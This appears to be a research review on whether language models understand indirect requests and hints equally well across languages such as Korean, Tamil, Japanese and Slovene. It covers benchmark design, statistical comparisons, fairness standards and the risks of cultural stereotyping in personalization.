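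A prompt that reduces one kind of error can also increase another. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to interpret everything literally, its accuracy on literal meanings rose from 74.3% to 83.1%, but its accuracy on implied meanings fell from 84.7% to 57%. Step-by-step reasoning was a better compromise for DeepSeek-V3.2, raising its accuracy on literal meanings from 73.1% to 79.8% and lowering its accuracy on implied meanings only from 91.2% to 89.5%.

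Adding facts about a culture can help, as when GPT-4.5 began to use job titles after Tenzer and colleagues explained Japanese etiquette. But *CultureScope* found that incomplete information could lower scores, and that some models needed more information than others before their scores improved. Arif and colleagues warn that statements about a culture in a prompt may be outdated or wrong, and that models often rely on the prompt over what they have learned. An assistant told that Japanese people never ask for anything directly might look for hidden requests in everything a Japanese user writes.

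### Clarifying questions

An assistant that isn't sure whether a remark is a request can ask. *PragAlign* (2026) describes a system that helps people write suitable replies in Chinese and Japanese. The system considers details such as the relationship, the audience and the urgency, not just a cultural label. It asks about a missing detail only when the answer could change the reply, for example its content or tone.

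None of the studies cited here measures what such questions cost the user, but a simple calculation shows what the cost depends on. Asking saves time on average if

chance of a wrong guess × time lost through a wrong guess > time needed to answer the question

Suppose a wrong guess about what the user wants wastes two minutes of their time, and answering a clarifying question takes ten seconds. If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong, guessing wastes 24 seconds on average, so it should ask. At 5%, the average loss is only 6 seconds, so it should guess. If a model understands hints less well in Korean than in English, Korean users will have to answer more of these questions to get the same help.

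People often hint to avoid asking openly. Besides taking time, a question such as "Would you like me to do that for you?" makes them say yes or no to a request they had left unspoken. This may not matter to someone who has typed "It's cold in here" to a heating system, but it could embarrass a user who raised a medical problem indirectly. When the hint is in someone else's message, the assistant usually can't ask the person who wrote it. The director's assistant can ask the director whether he wants to confirm the room for Thursday, but he may not know what his employee meant either.

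A model also has to recognize that a remark could be a request before it can ask what the speaker meant. If it treats the Tamil host's "What is the rush?" as an ordinary question, it has no reason to ask for clarification.

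## Whether existing tests can compare languages

Most of the evidence on how well models understand requests in different languages comes from comparing test scores. If a model gets 90% of the English items right and 80% of the Korean ones, it may well be worse at understanding Korean requests, or the Korean items may be harder, even for Koreans. The Korean items may also be badly worded, have more mistakes in the answer key, or happen to include a few that are difficult for this model.

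A difference in scores can show unequal understanding only after researchers rule these explanations out. Native speakers should find the two sets of items about equally hard, or the comparison should adjust for the difference in difficulty. The marking should be equally accurate in both languages, and the gap in scores should be too large to be explained by the choice of items. None of the tests described so far meets all these conditions for indirect requests.

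### Translated, adapted and native-authored items

Translating the same items into every language seems to guarantee equal difficulty, but it doesn't, even in mathematics. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated maths problems in 11 languages and translated exam questions in 7. They estimated how difficult each item was in each language with a standard formula from educational testing:

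P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. After the researchers corrected for some languages being harder overall, 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the exam items were still significantly harder or easier than in English. The average shift for a maths item was 1.14 units of b. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem in English, making the problem harder by that amount lowers its chance to 1 / (1 + e^1.14), or about 24%.

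All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle awkward translations better. But science questions kept their relative difficulty better than questions in other subjects did, and hints depend far more on their wording and setting than arithmetic problems do.

Translated items also leave out local knowledge. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models by their scores on machine-translated exam questions and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The rankings largely agreed when both kinds of test covered similar school and university subjects (a Kendall's tau of up to 0.89). The figure was 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events, though part of the drop may come from the format, since this was the only test with open answers. Understanding an invitation to "wet your hands and go" depends on local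 knowledge, so it is more like answering the questions about Sweden than the ones on school subjects.

The linguists Mojca Brglez and Špela Vintar met these problems when they built the first Slovene tests of implied meaning, described in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025). They started from the English version of the test by Park and colleagues, who had machine-translated it from Korean and edited it by hand. In one item, Emily comes back from the Middle East, spends the summer at a "forest resort" and tells a friend, "It was so green." One answer option is that she was disappointed to have gone "to a forest beach instead of a beach".

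Some English items were so unclear that the Slovene translators machine-translated the other language versions to find out what the speaker meant. In other items, the editors had adapted the remark but not the answer options. These flaws also affect the comparisons by Park and colleagues. The best models they tested scored higher in Korean than in English, and faulty English wording could be one reason.

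Adapting an item to a new culture fixes the wording but can change what the item tests. In a second set of items, written in English by psychologists, a mother says of her son's new girlfriend, "This young lady is 100% polyester." A literal translation would mean little to Slovenes, so in the Slovene version the mother suggests that the girlfriend is insincere by saying she "is playing blind mice", a reference to a children's game. A model may know one of these expressions and not the other, however well it understands the two languages in general.

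Adapting a test from English can also hide a gap in how well a model understands the two languages. Cao and colleagues dropped five English jokes because nobody could reproduce the puns in Chinese. That was reasonable, but a test built this way leaves out meanings that only one of the languages has. An adapted test also starts from English situations, so a model could answer an item by relating it to an English equivalent. Brglez and Vintar suspect that this helped the models in their study, and that some models had already seen the original items in training.

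Native authors can write about situations that no English test would contain, such as the Tamil farewell, but nothing ensures that their items are as hard as those in another language. In READI, Kim and colleagues combined native-authored Korean items with adapted English ones, so the two sets differ in origin as well as language. One person's habits can also shape a whole set. Singh and colleagues had a single author for each Indian language, and a Tamil speaker of another age or region might have written different hints.

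### A human baseline for each language

Scores from native speakers make it possible to compare sets of unequal difficulty. Let H be the native speakers' score and M the model's, with K for Korean and E for English. The fair comparison is

(H_K − M_K) − (H_E − M_E)

The first bracket is how far the model falls short of Koreans on the Korean items, and the second is how far it falls short of English speakers on the English ones. A positive result means that the model falls further short in Korean.

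This correction can reverse a result. The table shows average scores on the sitcom questions used by Cao and colleagues.

| Who answered | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 76.67% | 82.50% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 86.67% | 90.00% |
| Average of eight models | 49.58% | 47.85% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 3.3 points higher in Chinese than in English, but it beat native speakers by only 7.5 points in Chinese, compared with 10 in English. Measured against native speakers, which is the fair comparison, it did 2.5 points worse in Chinese. For the average of the eight models, the gap between the languages grows from 1.7 points to 7.6 on this measure.

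These baselines are rough because they come from only ten native speakers per language. A model that scores above the English baseline agrees with the answer key more often than the English speakers did, but that doesn't mean it understands English better than they do.

The Slovene results show that a score can mislead without a human baseline. Brglez and Vintar collected questionnaires from 57 people, who each answered 50 questions. When prompted in Slovene, GPT-5 scored 67% on remarks that break Grice's maxim of clarity. This was one of its lowest scores for any kind of remark, but native speakers also scored 67%. GPT-5 did fall behind on remarks that give more or less information than expected, scoring 66% against native speakers' 81%. This gap is more worrying for requests, because a hint usually gives less information than expected.

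### How much a small test can show

Even with perfectly matched items, a small test leaves a lot of room for chance. For two independent scores, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(p_E(1 − p_E)/n_E + p_K(1 − p_K)/n_K)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. For GPT-5.2's scores on READI's 45 English and 57 Korean items, this gives

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/45 + 0.78 × 0.22/57) ≈ 0.16

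The table applies the same calculation to five of the models, treating the items as independent.

| Model | English minus Korean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| HyperCLOVA | −0.01 | −0.17 to 0.15 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.42 |
| InternVL 3.5 (8B) | 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.45 |

Chance in the choice of items probably does not explain the whole gap for the two open models. For the three commercial models, the results are compatible with no gap, but also with a lead of 15 points or more in English. READI is too small to show that these models understand both languages equally well.

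A much larger test would be needed to detect a gap like Gemini 3's. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 93% in English and 88% in Korean. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, researchers would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.93 × 0.07 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.05² ≈ 535

items in each language. That is about ten times as many as READI has. Testing more models doesn't make up for this, since they all answer the same items.

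The formula also gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations with 100 items that intervals of this kind for a single score contained the true value 92.5% of the time, not 95%. The problem is most obvious with perfect scores, such as those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on strong hints in English, where the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which the paper recommends for single scores, runs from about 80% to 100% for 15 correct answers out of 15. For Qwen3's gap between English and Korean, combining the Wilson intervals for the two scores gives about 0.05 to 0.40, which excludes zero, so the conclusion stands.

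Similar items add further uncertainty. For example, a model that misunderstands one TaarofBench scenario is likely to misunderstand its two variations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for such groups can make the standard error more than three times as large. Results should therefore include the number of separate scenarios as well as the number of items.

### Answer formats, judges and scripts

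Multiple-choice questions can distort a comparison between languages because some sets of options make the right answer easier to guess. If the wrong answers are easier to rule out in Korean than in English, a model can score equally well in both languages while understanding Korean less well. Comparing a multiple-choice test in one language with an open-ended test in another would be even more misleading. On questions about unspoken meaning in Japanese, for example, Gemini 3 Flash scored far higher when the questions were open-ended than when they were multiple-choice.

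Researchers often use another language model to mark open answers. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges in 25 languages and found that their verdicts were inconsistent across languages. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged about 0.3. Consistency was especially poor in languages with little digital text. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem, though combining several judges helped.

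A judge that is less accurate in one language can create a gap or hide one. Suppose a model replies suitably to 70% of requests in both English and Tamil, and the judge accepts 95% of the suitable replies in each language. If it also accepts 10% of the unsuitable English replies but 40% of the unsuitable Tamil ones, the measured scores are

English: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 ≈ 70%

Tamil: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 ≈ 79%

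The model would appear to be 9 points better in Tamil. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers and warns that model judges often make errors in this direction, overestimating performance in languages with little digital text. Only one of the 33 papers combined the verdicts of several judges.

Automatic scoring of translations has a similar weakness. In the study by Singh and colleagues, COMET's scores correlated with a native speaker's marks at 0.85 in Hindi but only 0.68 in Malayalam. Of the five topics, speech acts had the lowest correlation (0.76). Each language had only one human rater, so some of the difference between Hindi and Malayalam may come from the raters.

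The choice of script also affects comparisons. When Singh and colleagues replaced Latin letters with each language's own script, some scores rose sharply, while others, such as that of Cohere's Command A in Hindi, didn't change. In Latin letters, the models split an average Malayalam word into about four pieces and an average Hindi word into about two. Researchers who use only one script could therefore mistake trouble with spelling for trouble with hints. Where people use both scripts, a test should include both and report their scores separately.

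### Disputed readings and over-interpretation

Most tests have one correct answer per item, even though native speakers often disagree about hints. If 60% of speakers take a remark as a request and 40% as a complaint, a model that chooses "complaint" gets no credit. This is a bigger problem for comparing two languages if one has more such items than the other.

Researchers could instead score each of the model's answers by the share of native speakers who chose it, so "request" would earn 0.6 and "complaint" 0.4. The highest possible score on this item would be 0.6, and researchers could compare how far the model falls below the maximum in different languages. This scoring also distinguishes a defensible minority reading from one that no native speaker would accept.

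Many tests also barely check for over-interpretation. Every READI item is an indirect request, so a model that labels everything a request would lose no points for it. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of real requests in both English and Korean, but also mistakes 5% of ordinary English remarks and 30% of ordinary Korean ones for requests. A test like READI would show no gap between the languages. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives 85 points in English and 60 in Korean, a serious difference for anyone using an assistant that acts on the requests it detects.

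The Slovene test includes some literal remarks. GPT-5 interpreted 97% of them correctly and native speakers about 95%, so it showed no general tendency to over-interpret. But these remarks are different sentences from the indirect ones, and many are probably easy to recognize as literal. Koo and colleagues' method of putting the same sentence in two settings is a stricter check. Li and colleagues used this method in English and Chinese. In English, models missed requests more often than they mistook literal remarks for requests, so the two kinds of error need separate figures.

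### Which languages and models the tests cover

The table compares six tests of implied meaning. Not all of them are mainly about requests.

| Test by | Languages | Source of the items | Native speakers' scores | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | English, Korean | English adapted from research, Korean native-authored | None | Gemini 3 |
| Cao and colleagues | English, Chinese | Mostly adapted from English, some from each language's television | Sitcom questions only | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
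| Singh and colleagues | Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil, Malayalam | Native-authored | None | Gemma 4 |
| Brglez and Vintar | Slovene | Adapted from English | Yes, for the larger set | GPT-5 |
| Park and colleagues | English, German, Korean, Chinese | Translated from Korean and edited | None | Claude 3 Opus |
| Koo and colleagues | Korean | Korean only | Yes | Claude 3 Opus |

The tests in the table can't yet be used to compare languages fairly on indirect requests, because none has native speakers' scores for such requests in more than one language. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a Japanese test that is a step towards such a comparison. It covers features including indirect refusals and the choice of honorific verb forms. The first version has 56 items for each feature, and the next will add matching English items and checks by independent native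 speakers.

None of the studies discussed here tested the strongest public models of December 2026. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best model in the table, is older and lighter than those. Chen and colleagues used the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra, but only in English. The sizes of the reported gaps may therefore be out of date, but the faults in the tests would also distort newer models' results.

### A study that would settle the question

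A decisive study would need languages that differ both in how people ask for things and in how much training text is available. English, Korean, Persian, Hindi, Tamil and Polish would be a reasonable choice. Several native speakers of each language, of different ages and from different regions, would work from the same list of situations, such as a junior employee who needs a room confirmed or a guest who is cold. They would write what someone in their own community might say, without seeing the other teams' work.

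Each remark would appear in two settings but be a request in only one. For example, a guest beside an open window might say "It's cold in here", and so might a technician checking a refrigerated warehouse. Every language would have equal numbers of conventional requests, strong hints and mild hints. A separate question about each remark's literal meaning would show whether the model had understood it.

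At least 30 native speakers would read each item and explain the remark in their own words before seeing any options. Nobody should see the same remark in both settings, because the contrast would reveal the purpose. The researchers would keep the items that people disagreed about and record how the answers split.

The number of remarks depends on how much the model's shortfall varies from one remark to the next. If its standard deviation is s and the smallest gap worth detecting is d, each language needs about

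2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

remarks. With s = 0.3 and d = 0.05, this comes to about 565. The value of s is a guess, so a small pilot study would have to measure it first. Looking for differences between the three levels of indirectness would take considerably more.

Each model would also have to reply to the remark as an assistant with access to messages, a calendar and household devices, without any hint that it was taking a test. Native speakers who didn't know which model had written a reply would judge whether it treated the remark as a request, and whether that was right. They would judge other native speakers' replies to the same remarks in the same way. Multiple-choice questions could still be useful as a second measure, to show whether a model that gave a poor reply could at least recognize the right interpretation.

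To find out why a model fails, bilingual speakers would translate a sample of the Korean items into English, with notes on any honorifics that English can't express. A model that misses a hint in Korean but interprets it correctly in translation probably has trouble with the Korean language. If it misses the hint in both versions, it may not have learned how Koreans use such remarks, or it may be poor at this kind of inference in general. English speakers with no knowledge of Korea would also answer the translated items. If the model's wrong answers match theirs more closely than chance and literal reading can explain, that would be good evidence that the model follows English speakers' conventions.

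Finally, volunteers in each country could contribute messages they had sent to other people and to chatbots, and explain what they had wanted. People who received messages could say how they had understood them. Researchers could then see how often people hint outside a test, including the hints that observers of recorded conversations miss because nobody acted on them. Both sides would have to consent, and people might hold back their most delicate requests. The researchers should keep most of the items private until they have finished testing, because they can't tell whether a model trained on the answers would have understood the remarks without them.

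## What fair treatment of different requesting styles would require

A model can understand each form of request equally well in two languages and still fail speakers of one language twice as often, if they more often use the forms it understands poorly. Whether that is unfair depends on what should be equal. One standard is equal accuracy on each form of request, so that a model recognizes Korean hints as reliably as English ones. Another is equal accuracy for each group of users across all the requests they make. A third possible standard is that all users should need the same effort to be understood, where effort includes rephrasing, answering extra questions and giving up their usual way of asking.

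### How the standards conflict

Suppose a model is right on 95% of conventional requests and 70% of hints in both language A and language B. Speakers of A hint in 10% of their requests and speakers of B in 40%. These shares are invented, since the available counts of indirect prompts cover only English. The model's rates of misunderstanding are

A: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

B: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%

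The model understands each form of request equally well in A and B, but it misunderstands speakers of B more often overall. To lower B's rate of misunderstood requests to A's 7.5%, the model would have to understand about 89% of hints in B while still understanding only 70% in A. It would then appear biased against speakers of A on a test of hints. Making the model worse at understanding A's requests would also equalize the groups, but nobody would benefit.

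Clarifying questions can reduce errors but increase the difference in effort between speakers of the two languages. If the model asked about every hint and always understood the reply, it would misunderstand only 4.5% of requests in A and 3% in B. But speakers of B would answer 40 questions for every 100 requests, and speakers of A only 10. If everybody instead stopped hinting and used conventional requests, the error rate would be 5% in both languages, but speakers of B would have to change their habits much more.

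The conflict would disappear if the model understood hints as well as conventional requests, because each group's mix of the two would no longer matter. This is a good goal, but better training can't fully achieve it because native speakers disagree about some hints. While the gap remains, accuracy by group is the most useful of the standards because it counts the failures people experience. It should be paired with a measure of users' effort, because otherwise a developer could meet it by teaching everyone to ask like speakers of A.

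Group averages also hide differences between individuals. In both A and B, the model misunderstands 5% of requests from a speaker who never hints and 30% from one who always does. In this example, speakers of B are misunderstood more often on average only because more of them hint.

### What a misread request costs

Suppose a patient hints at a request for a refill by writing to a clinic's automated assistant, "I've only got two tablets left," and the assistant tells her to keep them somewhere dry. People can decline a hint by ignoring it, so she can't tell whether the clinic missed her request or turned it down. She may run out of tablets before she asks openly.

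If she does ask again, she has needed an extra turn to get what a more direct patient would have got at once. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) calls this kind of burden on people who use English as a second language "an equity cost", and the point applies equally to people who hint.

Mistaking a refusal for consent can do more damage. A worker who doesn't want a Saturday shift might answer, "I'll have to see." If a scheduling assistant then puts him on the rota, he must either work the shift or refuse openly, which he was trying to avoid. Models have already made a similar mistake, taking the Hindi refusal "Let's see, I'll try" as a sign that a guest planned to come.

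Direct speakers can also be treated unfairly. A Polish customer who writes "Send me the invoice" may not mean to be rude, but a model that rates the tone of messages could label her hostile, and staff who see the label may treat her worse. There is some evidence that models judge tone less accurately for some groups, though it comes from reviews, not requests. In *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024), people wrote food reviews and models guessed the rating each writer intended. GPT-4o was right for 84% of the reviews by non-native English speakers but only 77% of those by native speakers. About 60% of its errors on native speakers' reviews were too positive, compared with 50% for non-native speakers. Perhaps native speakers were more in the habit of softening their criticism, and the model missed this.

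### Whether the manner of asking changes the answer

Even when a model understands what people want, it may give better answers to some ways of asking than to others. Researchers have tested this mainly by varying how polite or fluent a prompt is, not by turning requests into hints.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, gave models exam questions in English, Chinese and Japanese, with instructions at eight levels of politeness. Native speakers ranked the instructions to check that the levels were in the right order. The table shows some of the scores. The Chinese scores use a different scale, with a maximum below 100.

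| Language | Model | Most polite | Fourth-rudest | Rudest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 51.9 |
| English | GPT-4 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| Chinese | GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 19.6 |
| Chinese | GPT-4 | 29.7 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Japanese | GPT-3.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 44.8 |
| Japanese | GPT-4 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 71.2 |

Extreme rudeness lowered GPT-3.5's scores in all three languages, and it cut Llama 2's English score to 28.4, about half its score with the politest instructions. Yin and colleagues conclude that the best level of politeness depends on the language, which was true of GPT-3.5 but not of GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did best with the politest instructions in English, moderately polite ones in Chinese and the second-rudest in Japanese. GPT-4 did best with the fourth-rudest instructions in all three languages.

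Later studies suggest that ordinary differences in courtesy have little effect on the better models. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. The test had only 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two questions. A longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), repeated the test and reported 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones.

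Another experiment used 570 questions in seven tones, from flattery to threats. Accuracy varied by about two points for GPT-4o and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 11 to 12 points for two smaller models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Most of that variation came from flattery, insults and threats, which few people use to ask for help. But GPT-5-nano also scored 2.1 points lower with very polite prompts than with neutral ones, so elaborate courtesy can slightly reduce accuracy.

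Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing direct and indirect requests in *No Universal Courtesy*. Their prompts included plain commands, such as "Explain quantum entanglement", and apologetic questions asking for the same thing. They scored 22,500 answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and concluded that deferential, indirect prompts work best in Hindi. But only two of the five models, Claude and Llama, did best with such prompts in Hindi. Without Llama, the average score was 0.53 for deferential prompts and 0.52 for plain commands, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Spanish, all five models did best with blunt or challenging prompts. The lower scores in Hindi and Spanish than in English are weak evidence of worse answers, because the scoring relied partly on a readability formula and a grammar checker designed for English.

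Fluency may matter more than politeness. Reusens and colleagues found only small differences between native and non-native English speakers on questions with a correct answer. GPT-4o got 94% right with prompts by native speakers and 93% with prompts by non-native speakers, most of whom spoke English very well. Zhou and colleagues tested a much wider range of fluency. They had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of proficiency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They rated several aspects of fluency, such as vocabulary and organization, on a four-point scale. Each extra point on one aspect was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger gave answers about 0.21 points better.

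Part of this effect may come from missing information. The researchers produced the weakest prompts by asking for vague or even off-topic content, which would make any request harder to fulfil. Machine translations may also differ from what Chinese speakers write in English. Still, the weak English that leads some people to use a model may also reduce the help they get from it.

### Email drafts that change how people ask

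People increasingly use models to write requests, and the result may not sound like something they would have written themselves. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* with 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language, one asking for a favour, one disagreeing with a decision and one refusing a task. They wrote the first email alone and could edit an AI draft for each of the other two.

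One draft was direct and the other was heavily softened. When asking for leave to attend a friend's wedding, the writer of the direct draft says that missing the event is "truly not an option". The writer of the softened draft apologizes repeatedly and calls the request selfish. The researchers counted apologies, hedges, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese participants used significantly more of these markers than the Americans. The table shows how the drafts changed the average count.

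| Participants | With the direct draft | With the softened draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Drafts in the less familiar style changed Japanese emails about 16 times as much as drafts in the familiar style, and American emails about 9 times as much. Participants' reliance on the drafts explains this more simply than a special vulnerability to foreign styles would. They kept most of each draft, and on average 87% to 95% of the words in their final emails came from it. People who submit a draft almost unchanged will move further from their own style when the draft is further from it.

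The statistical analysis supports this. After adjusting for the draft and other factors, Sakai and colleagues found that each extra marker in a person's own style reduced the change by 0.93. The final email therefore depended on that style roughly as follows, where *a* stands for the draft and the other factors:

final count = a + 0.07 × own count

Very little of the writer's own style remained. The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 0.07, because one short email is a rough measure of how someone writes.

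The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of everyday tools. The researchers chose the drafts with the greatest contrast, and nobody sent the emails. They also left out people who didn't open both drafts, including about a third of the Americans. The models' candidate drafts contained more softening when the prompts were in Japanese (10.5 markers per 100 words) than when they were in English (7.8). A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese may therefore get something less foreign than the direct drafts in the experiment. The count may miss some Japanese politeness because the researchers translated the emails into English before counting, although the coder also consulted the originals.

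Even so, a small change in style can matter in a message to a boss. Sakai and colleagues point out that an email with too little softening can seem disrespectful in a Japanese workplace, while too much does an American relatively little harm. The same change in the count would therefore not be equally harmful in both cases.

### The objection from stereotyping

Sakai and colleagues recommend adapting drafts to the writer's cultural style, but acknowledge that doing this automatically risks stereotyping. A model that uses nationality to guess how someone makes requests will misjudge people who don't fit the pattern, possibly throughout a conversation.

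Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, found this tendency when models predicted people's values. They gave seven models profiles of 1,000 survey respondents, with details such as age, education and continent, and compared the models' answers with each person's own. The profiles improved accuracy for five of the models, but also drew the answers towards those typical of the person's group. In 81% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own were. For a randomly chosen member of the same group, the figure would be about 50%.

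Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered this to 32% for GPT-5.1, but its answers then matched the person's slightly less well than when it had no information about them. The study didn't cover requests, but a model that defaulted to the group average in the same way would treat an unusually blunt Korean user like an average one.

Models may also favour conformity more for some groups than for others. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked models to choose between following a local custom and allowing a personal preference that conflicted with it. The models chose the preference more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and the custom more often in much of Asia and the Middle East. In a study with people from five countries, participants agreed with each other least when judging situations in their own culture, so people seem to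 see more room for disagreement there than an outsider would expect.

Bicultural people are the hardest to classify. A Korean American might hint to her grandmother, give her sister orders and write to her manager as other Americans would. Miao and colleagues mention such users as a reason not to personalize answers too strongly by culture. In *I, Robot?* (2025), a bilingual user's diary of a personalized communication aid, the model suggested *doradito*, a word young Argentines use for a nicely browned pizza crust, which was exactly what the user would have said. At other times it brought up the user's religious background when it was irrelevant to the conversation.

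### The reply that no default is neutral

A model that ignores culture still has to interpret "It's cold in here", and it will do so using the patterns it learned in training. Arif and colleagues found that naming a country helped most where the model's usual assumptions were furthest from local ones. People from those countries therefore have to explain more about themselves to get equally suitable advice, while many Americans can leave their country out. The bias exists even within English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares American and British English and finds that American English has an advantage in training data, in how models split words into pieces and in the text they produce.

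The default is not always American, though. *Metaphors We Compute By* found that it varies by subject, so a developer can't reliably correct it just by steering the model away from the American default.

This reply is right that refusing to guess doesn't make a model neutral, but that doesn't show that guessing from nationality is better. A model would answer much of the objection if it started with a weak guess and revised it as it learned about the individual. *HiCAP* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt dialogue to culture and personality, similarly recommends treating both as probabilities rather than fixed traits.

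Suppose a model expects 40% of remarks about a problem to be requests if they come from one group, and 10% if they come from another. It gives this expectation the same weight as ten remarks. It then learns that 2 of a user's next 20 remarks were requests. Its new estimate depends on which group it started from:

(4 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 20%

(1 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 10%

The difference has shrunk from 30 points to 10. After 190 remarks with 19 requests, the estimates would be 11.5% and 10%, so the initial guess would hardly matter. This works only if the model receives feedback on which remarks were requests, for example from users' corrections. The effect of a label such as "Korean user" may not fade this way if the label stays in the prompt.

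### Inferring, asking and letting users choose

When a model infers a user's style, the user doesn't have to do anything, but even a correct inference can make answers worse. Reusens and colleagues told models to respond as if the user were a non-native English speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on questions with a correct answer fell from 87% to 63%, partly because it sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Indonesian. It also scored 63% when the researchers wrongly labeled native speakers as non-native, so the label caused the drop, not the way people wrote. GPT-4o was hardly affected.

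Models can also keep making a wrong inference after the user has corrected it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied three small open models and found that a model could still treat a man as a woman if he mentioned hobbies such as clothing design, even though he had stated his gender. They tested age, gender, race and social class, not culture. If the same happens with culture, a model might still treat someone who says he prefers plain speech according to what it associates with his name or favourite food.

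Asking the user avoids a wrong guess, but it adds a turn and sometimes causes embarrassment. It makes most sense before an action that is hard to undo. If a worker answers "I'll have to see" about a Saturday shift, the assistant can mark him as unconfirmed and check before publishing the rota. When the patient mentions her last two tablets, the assistant can offer to request a refill, which she can accept or ignore. The assistant doesn't need a theory of either person's culture to respond in these ways.

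A setting lets users decide how the assistant responds to their indirect requests. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of how people respond to chatbots' communication styles, recommends basing style on preferences that users can see and change, not on demographic categories. A useful setting would describe what the assistant should do, such as "When I mention a problem, offer to fix it." A choice between "Japanese" and "American" would reintroduce stereotypes. Bicultural users would also need different settings for different languages or recipients.

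Models tend to follow a prompt's claims about norms, even false ones. When Arif and colleagues added a false statement about a country's customs, the share of suitable answers fell from 74.5% to 42.9% for the best of their three models and from 58.2% to 17.6% for the weakest. This suggests that a user's stated preference would strongly affect answers, but so would a developer's mistaken note about the user's country. Further training raised the share to between 85% and 93% despite the false statements. A model trained this way should still act on a user's statement that their own habits differ from their country's.

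Sakai and colleagues warn that users may find settings a burden, and many people can't easily describe how they ask for things. A setting also covers only the person who chose it, so a director's setting for his own remarks won't help his assistant interpret his employees' emails. A reasonable compromise is to start with cautious offers of help, learn from the user's corrections and let the user change the result at any time.

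### Reporting results by language

Publishing results for each language would help users and regulators see where a model is weak, but it wouldn't reveal every kind of unfairness. On a test split evenly between conventional requests and hints, the model in the opening example would score 82.5% in both languages. Its developer could truthfully report equal results even though the model misunderstood speakers of B twice as often.

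To detect unequal treatment of requesting styles, a developer would have to report accuracy for each form of request in each language, along with how often people use each form. The developer should also report how often the model mistakes other statements for requests and how many turns users need to get what they want. The report should give the rates for each language as well as the gap between languages, because the gap can shrink when results get worse for the language that was ahead. For writing assistants, Sakai and colleagues recommend testing the effect on users' communication style alongside grammar and task success. They add that a test within a single culture could miss effects like the ones they found.

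Results reported by language would still combine people with different habits, such as Arabic speakers in Morocco and Iraq. Separating these groups requires information about users' backgrounds, and *HiCAP* warns that data labelled by culture and personality may contain sensitive personal details. Developers could limit the risk by measuring these differences among paid volunteers who agree to share their backgrounds, instead of labelling every user.
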